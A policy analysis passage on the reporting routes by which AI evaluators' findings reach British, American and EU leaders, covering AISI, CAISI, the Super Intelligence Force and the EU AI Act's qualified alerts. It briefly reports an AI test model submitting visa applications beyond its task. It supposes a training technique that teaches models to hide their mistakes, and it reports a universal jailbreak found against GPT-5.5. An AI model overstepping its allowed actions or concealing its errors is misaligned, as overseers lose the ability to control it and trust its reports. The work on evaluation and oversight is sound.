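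That November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A tester's finding would normally go to the institute's head, then to senior officials in the department, then to the technology secretary, who can take it to the Prime Minister. The taskforce's staff already worked in the department, so the main change was to the reporting line.

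The testers gained some security in exchange. Hogarth's access depended on Sunak's interest in the subject, and Sunak left office in July 2024. The institute survived the change of government, as a directorate with its own budget and civil servants usually does. In 2025 Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his adviser on AI. She could then report findings to him without going through the department, but such access ends when the adviser leaves or is replaced.

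AISI's testers don't always have a firm finding to report. In April 2026 they examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and rated it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. After six hours of expert work, they also found a universal jailbreak, a way around all of its safeguards against misuse for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that AISI could not properly test the final version.

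If the Prime Minister had asked that week whether the model was safe to release, AISI could have told him only that it had broken the safeguards once and had been unable to check the fix. That would have served him better than being told that OpenAI had fixed the fault. But even a tester working in Downing Street could not have told him more, because OpenAI held the missing evidence.

### The United States before October 2026

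AISI's closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A tester's finding would have to go through CAISI's director, NIST's director and the Commerce Secretary to reach the President. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and every major American developer had agreed to take part.

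The Commerce Department also chooses CAISI's director. In April it reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but reversed the decision while he was being hired. The job went to Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Burns's work at two AI developers might have made him better at judging their claims or less independent of them.

The intelligence agencies have a separate route for cyber capabilities only. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted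 partners.

The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a right to be consulted through NIST's director. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers it significant that an intelligence agency leads the work instead of a civilian body like NIST. In practice the departments seem to share the work. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews, which by October had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

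Before the NSA's director designates a model, he has to consult the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, who both work in the White House. The President's staff should therefore routinely hear about models that are unusually good at hacking. The order has no similar step for models that deceive their users or help with biological weapons.

An outside evaluator would find it hard to use this route on purpose. The government keeps the criteria secret, so she can't tell whether her finding would put a model over the threshold. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in August the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, and that only selected companies would know the details. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued and obtained 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in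 *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

Neither American route reaches an official who can simply stop a release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the government has other leverage, such as its purchases, research funding and export controls. A President who heard a warning could threaten to stop buying a company's products, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

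### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his term for AI). It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the announcement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

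The force can coordinate, study and recommend. It has 120 days from its first meeting on 15 October, so its term ends in mid-February 2027. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the force is concentrating on current law and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Some of its members can do more in their own jobs. Ferguson, for example, heads an agency that can sue companies.

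AI evaluators do not appear to report to Trump's AI task force. According to Trump's announcement, the task force will coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The White House's account of the first meeting, reported in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, adds civil liberties advocates and law enforcement agencies. Neither list includes evaluators, and none of the task force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work.

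Instead, the force wants developers to report on themselves. Michael's committee is designing a system for them to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". It describes the force's first case as an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require developers to give such warnings.

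Even a legal requirement would leave a gap if only developers could file reports. Suppose an evaluator thinks a jailbreak is serious and the developer classes it as minor. The developer then doesn't report it, so officials never learn that anyone disagreed. If evaluators could file reports in the same system, officials would see both ratings and could ask about the difference.

Evaluators may be heard in the risk study that the force has commissioned from the President's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a veniture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, will lead it, and Curi describes both Sacks and Michael as wary of regulation that might slow developers down. George thought that whoever runs a debate for a president should be neutral between the options, and neither man is. Wiles, however, has encouraged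 some oversight behind the scenes. Evaluators may therefore find it harder to get an alarming finding into the report than to draw attention to it afterwards.

Congress created Clayton's post in 2004 to make the intelligence agencies work together, and officials hope he will also coordinate AI policy. Evaluators inside the government may remember that one of his predecessors removed two officials after a disputed assessment.

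Other parts of the government are appointing coordinators too. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force will be the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, and it can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation involving AI. If an evaluator took evidence of a crime to a federal prosecutor, the evidence would probably go through this task force before it reached Clayton.

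Some officials see less need for a route to the government because evaluators can go to boards. According to Curi, Kupor and others believe that outside audits and direct reporting to boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. Presumably they mean that investors could sue directors who ignored a documented warning. The threat of a lawsuit works only if the warning reaches directors in a form they can't claim to have misunderstood. It also gives them little reason to worry about harm to people who own no shares, unless that harm would cost the company money.

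### The European Union's qualified alert

Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. It has to set out the facts and its reasons.

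Only the panel can issue an alert, so an outside evaluator who discovered the split-request trick would have to persuade it that the trick was more than a fault in one product.

The Commission then decides what to do. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, it can demand documents from the developer, test the model or appoint experts to test it. If the risk is serious, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are much stronger than anything in the American order, but under Article 90 the Commission "may" use them and is not required to.

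Outsiders can't be sure whether the panel has ever issued an alert, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish one. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for these models began only in August 2026, so an alert would have had little time to lead to action.

The Act requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, which may also exclude some of the people who know most. A researcher from Apollo who has spent four months at OpenAI might not qualify, and her contract might stop her from telling panel members what she saw there.

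The following counts include only the heads of the bodies that a finding passes through, so more people than this could soften it.

| Route | Levels in between | Decision maker at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's taskforce, 2023 | One: its chair | Prime Minister |
| Britain's AISI | Three: the institute's head, the department's senior officials and the technology secretary | Prime Minister |
| America's CAISI | Three: the directors of CAISI and NIST, and the Commerce Secretary | President |
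| America's NSA, for cyber capabilities | Two: its director and the defense secretary | President |
| The EU's scientific panel, for an outside evaluator | Three: the panel, the AI Office and the director-general above it | European Commission |

### Developers' own access to leaders

The heads of AI companies can skip all of these levels. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force a week after he met the leaders of the largest companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also briefed the UN Security Council in September. Amodei met Wiles and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in April, while the Pentagon was treating his company as a supply chain risk. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips most developers use, advises Trump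 on AI.

Executives don't always use this access to play down the danger. Amodei, for example, has publicly called for developers to slow down. Developers also usually know more about their models than anyone else, but their accounts can be accurate and still leave out what an evaluator would have added. In April, OpenAI could truthfully have told a minister that it had acted on AISI's finding and that its own testers were satisfied. Someone from AISI would have pointed out that the institute had not confirmed the fix.

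A government could correct this with little effort. Before a minister or head of government discusses a particular model with its developer, the evaluators who tested the model could send her one unedited page on what they found and what they could not check. Meetings with developers about other subjects, such as chips or electricity prices, would not need one.

### One company in depth or several side by side

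An evaluator inside one company can read its training data and question its engineers, but she can't tell whether a fault she finds there also exists at its competitors. A government body can look at all the companies, but usually has less access to each.

Suppose five developers use a similar training technique, and there is a 5% chance that it teaches models to hide their mistakes. If it does, each developer has a 60% chance of seeing a clear example. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance of seeing something similar by coincidence. An evaluator inside one company who sees an example should raise her estimate from 5% to 24%. A government body that learned that exactly three of the five had seen one should raise its estimate to 69%, and could warn all five to stop using the technique.

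The government body loses this advantage if it can't look closely. If its tests catch only a third of the examples that the developers have seen, it would find on average one of every three. With one bad result and four that look clean, its estimate would be only 13%, further from the truth than that of the evaluator inside a single company.

American comparisons also leave out some models. Campus Technology cites reports that the framework excludes open models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Ropes & Gray expects that developers outside the United States may hesitate to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency. A foreign model with open weights could be as dangerous as any OpenAI model but be missing from the comparison.

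### What an evaluator may tell a government

Embedded evaluators could give governments the depth they lack, but their contracts limit what they can say. A government would normally get the same redacted report as the public, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The law overrides such contracts in a few cases. Under SB 53, a developer can't stop employees who work on severe risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or to federal authorities. This protection doesn't extend to outside evaluators such as Apollo's team. European law may cover more people. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors and their staff as well as employees. An embedded evaluator may therefore be safer telling the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act than telling AISI that a legal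 model is dangerous.

Developers could solve most of this by adding a clause to each contract that lets the evaluator send an urgent finding to AISI, CAISI or the AI Office, with a copy to the developer. A developer might reasonably fear that the finding would end up in a lawsuit, because California has already sued OpenAI over its incidents and the chairman of the FTC helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force. If developers expect this, they will show evaluators less. The clause could allow the government body to use the finding only for safety work, but a court or prosecutor might still be able to obtain it.

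### What a coordinator would need

A government office that received all these findings could not yet compare them properly. Suppose one developer reports that its safeguards stopped 98% of attacks and another reports 90%. Those figures would not be comparable if the first developer's testers spent an hour on each attack and the second's spent 40. The office would need both developers to report the same measure, such as how many hours an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's figure for an early version of GPT-5.5's safeguards was six hours, which a minister can compare with another model's figure without knowing how either model works.

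In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analyses a plan that OpenAI published in June and lists what else is missing. The voluntary commitments, state laws and European code that the plan builds on don't share definitions, thresholds or report formats. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control, one of the main dangers the plan covers. A developer could also withhold almost anything from its public report as proprietary. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, so that officials can check what the public version left out.

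The government has its own useful knowledge, such as classified intelligence about which groups are trying to build biological weapons. But Khan argues that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in testing models don't exist in a usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. The tester who knows what a model can do may work in a different department from the analyst who knows which groups want to misuse it, as FBI and CIA officers did before the September 2001 attacks.

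OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it evaluates. This would be quick, since the companies employ most of the experts, but each company would have a reason to favour tests that its own models pass. Khan thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers.

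The plan would also make CAISI's evaluation compulsory before a release, but CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little influence. Anthropic proposed a stricter system a week later, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed. The plan's deadline would do less damage if CAISI had to send its unfinished findings to the developer's board and the Commerce Secretary that day, with a list of the tests still to run.

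CAISI is better placed than the Super Intelligence Force to compare the findings, because it employs testers, has agreements with every major American developer and will still exist in March. But it lacks a reliable way to get the comparison to the President. Before its term ends, the force could recommend that CAISI's director send each comparison to the White House and the Commerce Secretary at the same time, with any dissent from the testers attached.
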